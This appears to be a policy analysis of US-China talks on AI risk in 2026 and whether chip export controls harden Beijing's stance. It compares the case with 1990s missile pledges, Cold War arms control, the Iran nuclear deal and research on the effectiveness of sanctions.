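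But a refusal was unlikely at the summit, because Xi was the host and both presidents had said in September that they intended to attend each other's autumn summits. Cancelling the bilateral meeting would have spoiled an event at which Beijing wanted to present itself as a defender of open trade. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to begin with something fairly easy, such as farm goods, before turning to AI and export controls. Officials who think this way could put off a dispute about chips for weeks without dropping their objections.

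The rule might damage the incident channel more than the summit. If a Chinese company lost control of a model it had trained on rented American chips in Thailand, a full report to Washington would reveal where it got its computing power, and BIS could then close that source. Beijing would have a reason to report late, leave out details or say nothing. No official has publicly raised this problem. The two governments would have to address it if they wanted companies to report honestly, perhaps by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls.

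### The November exchange and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another session of the AI Dialogue by the end of November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as part of it. There is no public record of a separate session of officials. On 23 November Brookings held an event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were advancing the dialogue and the channel. The next day Abiri proposed in a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. The magazine's caption still described the session as set for November.

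If the session was delayed, the chip rule could be the reason, which would support the hardening claim. But these talks had been delayed before. In May Bessent expected them to start within eight weeks, but they began about ten weeks later than that, while Washington was loosening its controls. The two governments had also left themselves little time to prepare three difficult subjects, with an APEC summit in the middle of the month. A Chinese statement that the rule had caused the delay would be much stronger evidence than the delay itself, but Beijing is not known to have made one.

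Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Lawder and Chiacu report that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce would probably be settled there. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new step on AI risk would have to come from the two presidents' meeting. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could give the AI Dialogue firmer dates.

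The order of the coming deadlines should make Beijing's position clearer. The truce expires on 10 January, and the period for obtaining licences ends about five weeks later. If Beijing offers incident-reporting rules in exchange for a softer remote-access rule, chips and AI risk will have become linked, which they were not in September. If it offers minerals instead, as it did in 2025, the AI talks will probably continue separately from chips.

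## China's missile pledges of the 1990s and the talks it has suspended

Between 1991 and 2000, Washington responded three times to Chinese missile sales by withholding satellites, computers or other equipment, and each time it eased the restrictions once Beijing promised to stop. This is the closest precedent for a bargain over chips and AI risk. The sanctions brought promises that Beijing had long resisted making, but Chinese companies evaded most of those promises.

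### Three rounds of sanctions and promises

The promises concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that a small group of industrial countries set up in 1987. Its members restrict sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and equipment for making them. China had no say in drafting it. The fullest account of the bargaining is *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with US and Chinese officials. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012), a report for the US Congress, covers the sanctions and later Chinese transfers.

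| Round | American demand | Restriction | Relief offered | Chinese promise | How well Beijing kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Observe the regime's guidelines | Missile technology, fast computers and new satellite licences | An end to the sanctions | To observe the guidelines | It cancelled a sale to Syria but delivered M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | A firmer promise that covers the M-11 | High-technology exports, including some satellites | An end to the sanctions | To export no ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of exceeding the limits | It stopped selling complete missiles of this class, but Chinese companies sold parts and production equipment |
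| 2000–01 | Stop helping foreign missile programmes and publish export controls | Satellite launch licences, with further sanctions threatened | New launch licences and a waiver for past sales | To help no country develop missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a control list | Shipments to Pakistan reportedly continued in 2001; Beijing published the list in August 2002 |

The 1991 sanctions hit two Chinese companies. One, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also launched satellites for foreign customers at $15 million to $30 million each. Washington had opened this business to China in 1988, when Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci offered to license American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets and received a vague assurance about missile sales. By 1991, Washington could therefore take away launch business that the company already valued.

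President George H. W. Bush announced the sanctions in May 1991, and an American envoy told Beijing that Washington would not impose them if China committed to the regime. Beijing refused, and the sanctions took effect in June. Secretary of State James Baker obtained the promise in November, during the first public visit to China by a senior American official since the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Beijing confirmed it in a letter in February 1992, and Kan dates the end of the sanctions to 23 March.

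Medeiros gives the sanctions much of the credit but also describes another cause. Deng Xiaoping, China's senior leader, wanted to end the country's isolation and restart his economic reforms, which both required better relations with Washington. Beijing learned from the sanctions what it would have to do to improve relations, but they might have achieved much less if its leaders had not already wanted better relations.

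The promise had a large gap because it probably did not cover the M-11 missile. China advertised the missile's range as 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead, just short of the regime's threshold. American officials thought the guidelines covered it because it could fly further with a lighter warhead. Baker told Congress that Beijing had agreed to include it, but years later he acknowledged to Medeiros that Beijing probably had not.

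In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Two months later China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to congressional testimony by a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16s. If so, a quarrel about Taiwan led Beijing to break a promise it had made to get technology sanctions lifted.

### The time sanctions stopped the talks

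Washington imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and Beijing threatened to reconsider its promise. American officials offered to waive the sanctions in return for a firmer commitment, but Beijing did not respond and refused further talks on weapons proliferation. In December President Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer to China and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions. In January Beijing agreed to resume talks.

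Beijing stayed away after a technology restriction and came back after Washington loosened it, as the hardening claim predicts. But Beijing had other grievances at the time. That summer American ships and aircraft had tracked the Yinhe, a Chinese cargo ship that the CIA suspected of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and Washington never apologised. Clinton had also made China's normal trade status depend on its human rights record. The missile talks made little progress until he dropped that condition in mid-1994, after which Beijing proposed a way to settle the dispute.

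In the joint statement of October 1994, China accepted that the missile guidelines covered any missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever its advertised range. That included the M-11. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, wrote that "history repeated itself", because Washington had again exchanged sanctions relief for a promise to follow the guidelines.

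Chinese companies then shifted from supplying missiles to supplying the means to make them. In 1995 Chinese officials said for the first time that their promise had never included the regime's annex, which lists the controlled parts and materials. According to Kan, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan.

Commercial rewards also became less effective. In April 1998 Beijing turned down an American offer of support for its membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime, more satellite launches and a standing waiver of the Tiananmen restrictions on satellites. Medeiros argues that Beijing had come to treat missile sales as a political matter tied to American arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later it did promise not to help missile programmes in South Asia, at a summit where Clinton said publicly that the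 United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

### The 2000 agreement

Relations then deteriorated again. *China and Non-Proliferation*, written for The National Interest by an American participant in the negotiations, links a rise in missile exports to India and Pakistan's nuclear tests, the 1999 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and arms sales to Taiwan. Washington stopped processing licences for satellite launches in February 2000 and threatened new sanctions.

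On 21 November Beijing promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that it would waive sanctions (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). An American official told Scoblic that Beijing was partly responding to a law that had given China permanent normal trade relations. Beijing may also have wanted to head off a bill in Congress that would have required sanctions. Kenneth Lieberthal, then Clinton's senior adviser on Asia, told Medeiros that Chinese leaders had decided by September to seek good relations with whoever won the presidential election.

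The agreement lasted less than a year. In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. Chinese officials replied that the promise did not cover contracts signed before November. Washington imposed sanctions on the company in September, and satellite exports to China were still banned two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* (2003).

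Beijing still carried out part of the bargain. In August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush, it published export regulations and a control list modelled on the regime's own. Until then, Chinese officials had relied on internal rules that outsiders could not read. Beijing applied to join the regime in 2004 but had not been admitted by 2012. By then the Bush and Obama administrations had imposed sanctions over Chinese weapons transfers 30 times, and Kan was still reporting sales to Pakistan and Iran.

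### Why the sanctions produced promises

Each round of missile sanctions covered particular goods. Washington could lift the sanctions quickly, and American officials told Beijing what it had to do in return. A Chinese leader could therefore weigh what China would give up by making a promise against the value of the satellites or computers, and could expect relief soon after promising.

Washington gave that relief before it could judge whether Beijing would keep its word. Checking was slow even though missiles are large and travel by ship. The Clinton administration did not officially determine until 2000, eight years after the delivery, that complete M-11s had reached Pakistan. Critics in Congress accused it of delaying the finding to avoid the sanctions that the law would then require. An American government that wanted a deal on AI would have the same reason to overlook violations.

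The missile dispute also hardened Chinese attitudes. Chinese experts had done almost no research on missile proliferation before Washington began to complain about it, so they formed their views during the dispute. Medeiros thinks this gave them a lasting bias against the regime. They objected that other countries had written the regime without China and that it left out fighter aircraft, which the United States sold and which could deliver the same weapons. In 1991 President Yang Shangkun quoted a saying that magistrates may set fires while ordinary people may not even light lamps.

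American diplomacy did better on nuclear exports. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and its companies were selling far less nuclear technology by the end of the decade. Medeiros attributes much of the difference to Chinese officials coming to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons hurt China too. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, which summarises Medeiros's later book of that name, likewise describes American diplomacy as helping Beijing recognise the dangers of proliferation.

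On this evidence, pressure works best on a government that already accepts part of the argument. AI risk seems to fall between the two cases. Chinese scientists have studied loss of control for their own reasons, and in 2024 they signed a statement setting red lines against it. But Beijing's complaint that Washington writes the rules alone is almost the same as its complaint about missiles.

### How a bargain over chips would differ

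The missile promises restricted what China sold to other countries, not the missiles it built for itself. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, which was Bessent's stated aim in May 2026. That could still be hard for Beijing, because Chinese companies publish many of their models. A limit on China's own AI development would go further than anything it agreed to on missiles.

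China would also be giving up much more in a deal on AI than it did in its missile pledges. Its largest missile deal of the period, a sale to Saudi Arabia, earned about $3 billion and disposed of missiles that its army was already retiring. Beijing could restrain a few arms exporters without changing its plans for the economy or the armed forces, and the exporters could earn money from satellite launches instead. Beijing expects AI to matter to nearly every industry and to its military, and Washington has no obvious substitute to offer.

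China depends far less on American goodwill than it did in 1991, when its launch companies relied heavily on American satellites and its leaders were trying to escape diplomatic isolation. In 2025 Beijing used its control of rare earths to get an American export rule suspended, and the following year it kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to license.

China could end the 1991 sanctions by changing its policy on missile exports, but a promise about AI safety would not satisfy Washington's wish to stay ahead of China. Washington has loosened some chip controls in exchange for minerals or money, but it has not publicly offered to lift a specific restriction in return for a specific step on AI risk.

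Washington could use the remote-access rule of November 2026 in that way. The rule covers a defined activity, and BIS can relax it by granting licences. Washington would still have to decide what it wanted from Beijing, such as a procedure for reporting AI incidents, and state it openly.

### The talks Beijing has broken off

If chip controls made Beijing unwilling to discuss AI risk, one might expect it to suspend the talks and blame the controls. It has often suspended talks in this way over other disputes. After the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in May 1999, it froze all talks with Washington on arms control and proliferation for about a year.

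On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures in Response to Nancy Pelosi's Visit to Taiwan*, 2022). It cancelled three sets of military meetings, including talks between regional commanders and talks on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants. The countermeasures did not mention AI, but the two governments had no official AI talks to suspend.

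China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024. Officials from the two countries had met the previous November. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) reports that in June 2024 Washington approved the sale to Taiwan of $300 million in spare parts for fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. On 17 July Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China had decided to "hold off" on another round of talks because of such sales.

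Technology restrictions may have contributed to that decision. Lin named the arms sales but also referred to other American actions without specifying them (Kulacki 2024, *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*). Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, believes those actions included restrictions on technology, markets and investment, but he is inferring this from a vague phrase.

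Six weeks later Beijing said it had agreed to a second round of AI talks, even though the dispute had stopped nuclear talks. However, American officials wanted the nuclear talks to reveal more about China's present and future arsenal, whereas China could exchange views on AI risk without revealing any secrets.

### What the lack of a suspension over chips would mean

As far as is known, Beijing has responded to American chip rules with complaints, trade measures and threats of countermeasures. Sullivan and the other Americans who have described the Geneva talks do not mention China suspending talks over chips.

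If Beijing has never suspended AI talks over chip controls, that counts against the strongest form of the claim that the controls hardened its position, but it is not strong evidence because Beijing has had few opportunities to do so. It had no official AI talks to suspend when BIS issued the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and none were planned when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The only opportunities were in the last weeks of Biden's term, after the December 2024 rule, and in the weeks after the November 2026 rule.

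Beijing may also prefer to answer chip controls with trade restrictions of its own. It has few ways to punish Washington for arms sales to Taiwan, so cancelling talks is a convenient protest. When the dispute is about chips, it can restrict exports of gallium or rare earths, which hurts American companies more than a missed meeting would.

A government can also abandon talks and not announce it for months. The nuclear talks had lapsed well before July 2024. Nobody had announced another round since November, and in January a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American proposals, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Xinhua's *China: US responsible for breakdown in arms control consultations* (2024) shows that Lin confirmed the halt only when a reporter asked about American accusations that China was refusing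 to talk.

The same could happen with AI. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington for the remote-access rule, it could leave a meeting date unconfirmed or fail to appoint anyone to the incident channel. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from slow preparation. The best evidence of retaliation would be meetings that were delayed each time Washington tightened restrictions and resumed each time it loosened them, as happened once in 1993 and 1994.

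### Why Beijing stays out of nuclear limits

China's position on nuclear weapons is another indication of how it might respond to a proposed limit on AI. During Xi's visit in September 2026, President Trump called for three-way arms control talks with China and Russia. On 16 October, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, she said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage. She added that the United States had a special responsibility to disarm first because of its huge arsenal.

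Beijing has not ruled out all nuclear talks. A day earlier its embassy in Washington had said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States respected China's key interests, Sputnik reported. Lin had set much the same condition in 2024. In November, according to another Sputnik report, the State Department said that Wang Yi and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had agreed on the importance of talks between leaders, possibly including a meeting with Russia, for goals such as denuclearisation. By December the three countries were due to discuss the narrower subject of reducing nuclear risk, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates. Risk-reduction measures such as hotlines need not limit the size of any country's arsenal.

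Part of this reasoning applies to AI. An equal freeze would leave China behind in AI as well as in nuclear weapons, so Beijing could argue that the leading country should restrain itself first. Chinese commentators made a similar objection to Amodei's slowdown. The nuclear case also suggests that Beijing can accept talks about accidents and crises long before it accepts limits, which is how it has behaved on AI so far.

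But Beijing would find it harder to claim that its AI models are on a different scale from American ones. In 2026 Americans estimated their lead at months, and companies around the world use Chinese models. China does have far less computing power, so Beijing would probably prefer to compare chips. China's small nuclear arsenal also makes it less dangerous to other countries, whereas a Chinese AI model could escape control and do serious damage even if a better American one existed. Being behind is therefore a weak reason to refuse safety tests or incident reports.

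China may also find it harder to accept being behind in AI than in nuclear weapons. Kulacki reports that at an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in 2024, Chinese experts told Americans that Beijing wanted enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack and did not seek to match the American arsenal. A country can meet that goal with a much smaller force. Nobody has identified a level of AI that would protect China in the same way regardless of the size of the American lead, so Beijing has more reason to keep trying to catch up.

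In McGuire's version of the pressure claim, Beijing will accept limits on AI once it is far enough behind. But Beijing cites being far behind in nuclear weapons as its reason to refuse limits on them, and it could make the same argument about AI if the American lead grew much wider. McGuire could reply that China's nuclear forces already deter an attack, so the nuclear gap does not frighten Beijing, while a gap in AI might. The nuclear record is not enough to settle that, but it suggests that being behind will not lead Beijing to accept limits unless it also feels unsafe.

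## The Soviet Union and Iran: embargoes, sanctions and arms control

China's missile pledges covered only exports. The closest precedents for limiting what a country builds for itself are the US-Soviet arms control treaties and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Soviet Union signed its treaties while under a Western technology embargo. Iran accepted limits after severe sanctions, but it had expanded its nuclear programme under those sanctions, and expanded it again after the United States abandoned the deal.

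### The Western embargo on Soviet technology

In 1949 the United States and its European allies secretly set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. When it ended in 1994, it had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. Members agreed on three lists of goods, covering nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial products with military uses, such as computers and semiconductors. A company that wanted to sell a listed product applied to its own government, and exceptions generally needed the consent of every member. In the 1950s the allies applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union.

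CoCom rested on an informal agreement, had about 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish members that broke the rules. Soviet agents evaded the embargo by buying Western machines through front companies and shipping them home through third countries, much as smugglers now move Nvidia chips. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) concludes that the embargo held back particular Soviet weapons but harmed the economy far less than communist mismanagement did.

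Moscow and Washington reached several major agreements while it was in force.

| Year | Agreement | Soviet position in nuclear weapons | State of the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Far behind | Shorter lists after revisions in 1954 and 1958 |
| 1963 | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty | Far behind | In force |
| 1972 | First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements | Near parity | Loosening as relations improved |
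| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Rough parity | Tighter after the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland |

None of these agreements included relief from the embargo. The two governments came closest to such an exchange in 1972, when President Nixon hoped to reward Soviet restraint in general with commerce, and they signed a trade agreement five months after SALT. But the treaties did not depend on the CoCom lists, and Moscow signed treaties both when the embargo was loosening and when it was tightening. Soviet leaders resented the embargo, and Mikhail Gorbachev was still calling many of its bans ridiculous in 1989.

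The Soviet government repeatedly accepted limits on its most important weapons while under a technology embargo, which is evidence against the strong form of the hardening claim. It is weaker evidence about chip controls, partly because the embargo did so little harm to the Soviet economy. The treaties also covered missiles, while the embargo covered computers and machine tools, so Moscow could accept a limit on missiles and keep trying to catch up in computing. Beijing would find it harder to separate an AI agreement from the chip controls, because the agreement would probably involve counting chips.

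### Whether being behind made Moscow agree

McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1959, is an exception. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets each original signatory inspect the others' stations at any time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under an informal moratorium, which held until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

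The word "zero" is too strong. The two governments had agreed on a nuclear ban with inspections in the Antarctic Treaty three years before the crisis, and they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. McGuire could reply that the treaty was not a bilateral nuclear negotiation and that the moratorium collapsed. The superpowers also gave up little by signing the treaty, as with the Lima pledge, because neither had much use for nuclear weapons in Antarctica. Even so, the crisis probably sped up an agreement that was already in preparation.

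The Baruch Plan is stronger evidence against the idea that a wide gap produces agreement. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. Countries would accept inspections and give up their veto over punishment for violations. Washington would destroy its bombs only once the system was working, but Moscow wanted them destroyed first. Moscow refused the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

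In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not, and Moscow responded by racing to build one. This is consistent with McGuire's version of the pressure claim, which requires the weaker side to lose hope of catching up as well as to feel afraid. Stalin had good reason for hope, since Soviet scientists needed only three more years and the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. But the example shows how hard it is to make a large country with capable scientists lose hope. Moscow's main objection was that the weaker side would have to stop first and trust the stronger one to follow. Chinese commentators raised a similar objection to Amodei's slowdown.

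The later agreements suggest that being behind affected the kind of limit Moscow would accept. In 1963, when it was far behind, it agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both sides could still test underground, so the Soviet programme could keep growing. Moscow accepted limits on the number of its long-range missiles only in 1972, when a freeze would no longer leave it in second place. By then it had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, although the United States was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile.

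If Beijing behaves the same way, it will accept rules on testing or incidents while it is behind but consider a cap on computing power only when it is close to parity, so a tighter embargo would delay any cap.

### The missile dispute of 1979–1987

The best historical case for pressure involves missiles rather than trade. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979, NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and to offer Moscow negotiations in the meantime. Moscow therefore knew the size and timing of the deployment, and that a negotiated agreement might prevent it.

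The talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this class, but Moscow refused to give up existing weapons in exchange for NATO not deploying new ones. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out. By the end of the year Moscow had also left two other sets of arms talks without agreeing on a date to resume.

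NATO kept deploying its missiles. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to start new talks, which opened that March. Gorbachev, who had just taken power, at first refused to agree to a deal on these missiles unless Reagan limited his planned missile defence system. He dropped that condition in February 1987, although Reagan had conceded nothing on missile defence. The treaty they signed in December banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles and Washington 846, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.

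Supporters of pressure argue that Moscow gave in once it saw that NATO would not back down. The American missiles frightened Soviet leaders because they could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, and Reagan's missile defence plan threatened them with technology they might not be able to match. The dates support part of this account. Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took over, so his change of policy cannot explain the return.

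The change of Soviet leader explains the INF Treaty much better than Western pressure does. Yuri Andropov faced the same Western missiles in 1983 and broke off the talks. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West so that he could reform the economy, and he no longer thought that the country's safety depended on matching every Western weapon. He accepted intrusive inspections that his predecessors had refused. Western pressure probably gave him an argument to use at home, but it had existed for years before anyone in Moscow used it that way.

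Someone judging NATO's decision in December 1983 would have concluded that pressure hardens an opponent, but by December 1987 might have concluded that it works. Beijing's conduct in the days after the November 2026 chip rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule will eventually make it more or less willing to negotiate. The technology embargo seems to have played little part in the missile dispute. In 1987 Washington was angrily pursuing a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, for selling the Soviet navy machines that made quieter submarine propellers, yet Moscow still signed the treaty that December.

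### Sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal

Uranium enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope needed for a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent. For years Washington demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, and Iran insisted it had a right to continue.

The United Nations, the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions sharply between 2010 and 2012. The United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half, but the number of its centrifuges multiplied over the same period.

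| Date | Sanctions | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2010 | Tightening | About 8,500 centrifuges installed at its main plant, and some uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent |
| Late 2013 | Near their most severe | About 19,000 installed in all, with roughly 10,000 enriching |
| 2016 to early 2018 | Nuclear sanctions lifted | 5,060 enriching, to no more than 3.67 per cent |
| April 2021 | American sanctions back in force since 2018 | Up to 60 per cent |
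| June 2025 | Still in force | 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent |

Iran's position changed after two further developments. In March 2013, American officials including Jake Sullivan signalled in secret talks in Oman that Washington might accept limited uranium enrichment. In June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the country's isolation. Iran, the United States and five other powers, including China, reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief.

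The sanctions helped bring about the agreement, because they gave Rouhani's promise of a better economy much of its appeal. But they had been severe for more than a year before Iran accepted any limit, and the agreement followed the American concession on enrichment. Iran had also used the delay to improve its bargaining position. With 19,000 centrifuges, it could give up thousands and still keep a working programme. Beijing's investment in its own chip industry could improve its bargaining position in the same way.

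President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions to get a stricter one. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. Iran started enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after sabotage at its main plant that it blamed on Israel, so sanctions were not the only cause. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that by June 2025 Iran's uranium stockpile was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, although UN inspectors had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

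The United States and Israel bombed the enrichment plants that month, and a second war, which began in February 2026, was still unsettled in November (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). Under a June memorandum, Iran would have at least diluted its uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). But by late November the talks had stalled over the stockpile (webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

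In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an article for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Dartmouth College political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works only if the target believes it can avoid them by complying. He argues that Washington has damaged that belief several times. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's government eight years after Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and then left the Iran deal despite evidence that Iran was complying. China was a party to that deal, so its diplomats know from experience that one American president's promise of relief may not bind the next.

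### What the statistics measure

Hufbauer and colleagues also tried to settle the matter by counting successes across 174 cases of sanctions from the First World War to 2000, which they divided into 204 observations because some cases had several targets or phases. They scored each observation out of four on how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and again out of four on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

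By that standard, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent, were successes. The success rate was 51 per cent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 per cent for major changes of policy or for weakening an opponent's military potential. A score of 9 counts as a success, but it means only that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the government partly achieved.

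The AI Dialogue of September 2026 shows how much the result depends on the second mark. If Beijing's agreement to an incident channel counts as a positive outcome, it earns a 3. An observer who thinks chip controls made a minor contribution gives them a 2, for a score of 6 and a failure, while one who thinks the contribution was substantial gives them a 3, for a score of 9 and a success. The scoring can't settle how much the controls contributed, because the observer has to judge that before calculating the score.

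In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the same study, which had counted 40 as successes. He accepted 5, or about 4 per cent of the 115. Of the other 35, he argued that force had directly or indirectly settled the dispute in 18. He found no evidence in 8 that the target had made the concession, and judged that 6 were not economic sanctions and 3 were indeterminate. Pape thinks sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship and modern governments can find substitutes for what they lose.

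Much of the difference arises because Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also credit them when they contribute to a larger campaign. Later research is closer to the higher figure. CNAS (2019) puts the consensus success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but only about 20 per cent for most targeted ones, including those aimed at a single sector.

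Chip controls don't fit easily into any of these counts. Pape distinguishes economic sanctions, which hurt a country's economy until its government changes policy, from a strategic embargo, a kind of economic warfare that denies an opponent particular goods to slow its military progress. Such an embargo coerces, if at all, by convincing the opponent that it can no longer achieve some of its aims. CoCom was a strategic embargo, and so are the chip controls. McGuire's argument relies on the same mechanism, so the success rate of economic sanctions is not direct evidence for or against it.

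The nuclear cases in Hufbauer and colleagues' study are closer to what McGuire has in mind. Hufbauer and colleagues find that withholding components such as centrifuges probably delayed the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran by years. But once leaders had made a nuclear capability an overriding goal, sanctions no longer changed their minds. Chip controls could similarly slow Chinese AI for years without making Beijing more willing to accept a limit.

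### Threats that work leave no record

Any count of imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that succeeded, because a government that gives way in advance is never sanctioned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 governments would like nuclear weapons. Thirty depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other 20 go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and 2 stop. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy stopped 32 of the 50 governments.

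In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested this idea on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, countries that depended on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start nuclear programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the governments still pursuing weapons were mostly isolated and had little to lose.

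There are exceptions. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller's doctoral thesis, finds that a credible threat of sanctions can halt an existing nuclear programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. Taiwan is a convincing example, and Hufbauer and colleagues also count it as a success. The thesis also uses Pakistan as an example, but Hufbauer and colleagues count it as a failure because it eventually built the bomb.

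Miller's account of when sanctions succeed fits China poorly. China needs American chip technology, but it doesn't rely on the United States for its defence, and its AI industry was well established before the first controls. Washington also did not tie the controls to a demand on AI risk that Beijing could have met to avoid them. US pressure could still have had a hidden success if Beijing agreed to some of the talks to discourage a rule that Washington then never issued. No public evidence points to such a bargain, but it would leave little public trace.

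### The conditions for agreement, applied to chips

Pressure came before a binding limit in both the Soviet missile dispute and the first round with Iran. Their circumstances were similar in many ways.

| Condition | Missile dispute | Iran, 2013–2015 | Chips and AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear demand | Scrap the SS-20s | Limit enrichment and admit inspectors | No public demand |
| Terms the target could accept | Both sides give up the same class of missile | Iran keeps some enrichment | None proposed; an equal freeze would leave China behind |
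| Relief the target could believe in | Both sides destroy missiles under inspection | Relief once inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps | Doubtful after repeated reversals |
| Steady pressure | NATO deployed despite large protests | Europe joined the oil sanctions | Washington loosened its own controls in 2025 |
| Leaders who wanted a new relationship | Gorbachev | Rouhani | Xi wants stability, but shows no sign of wanting limits |
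| A way to check compliance | Inspectors at missile bases | UN inspectors at nuclear sites | Technology still immature |

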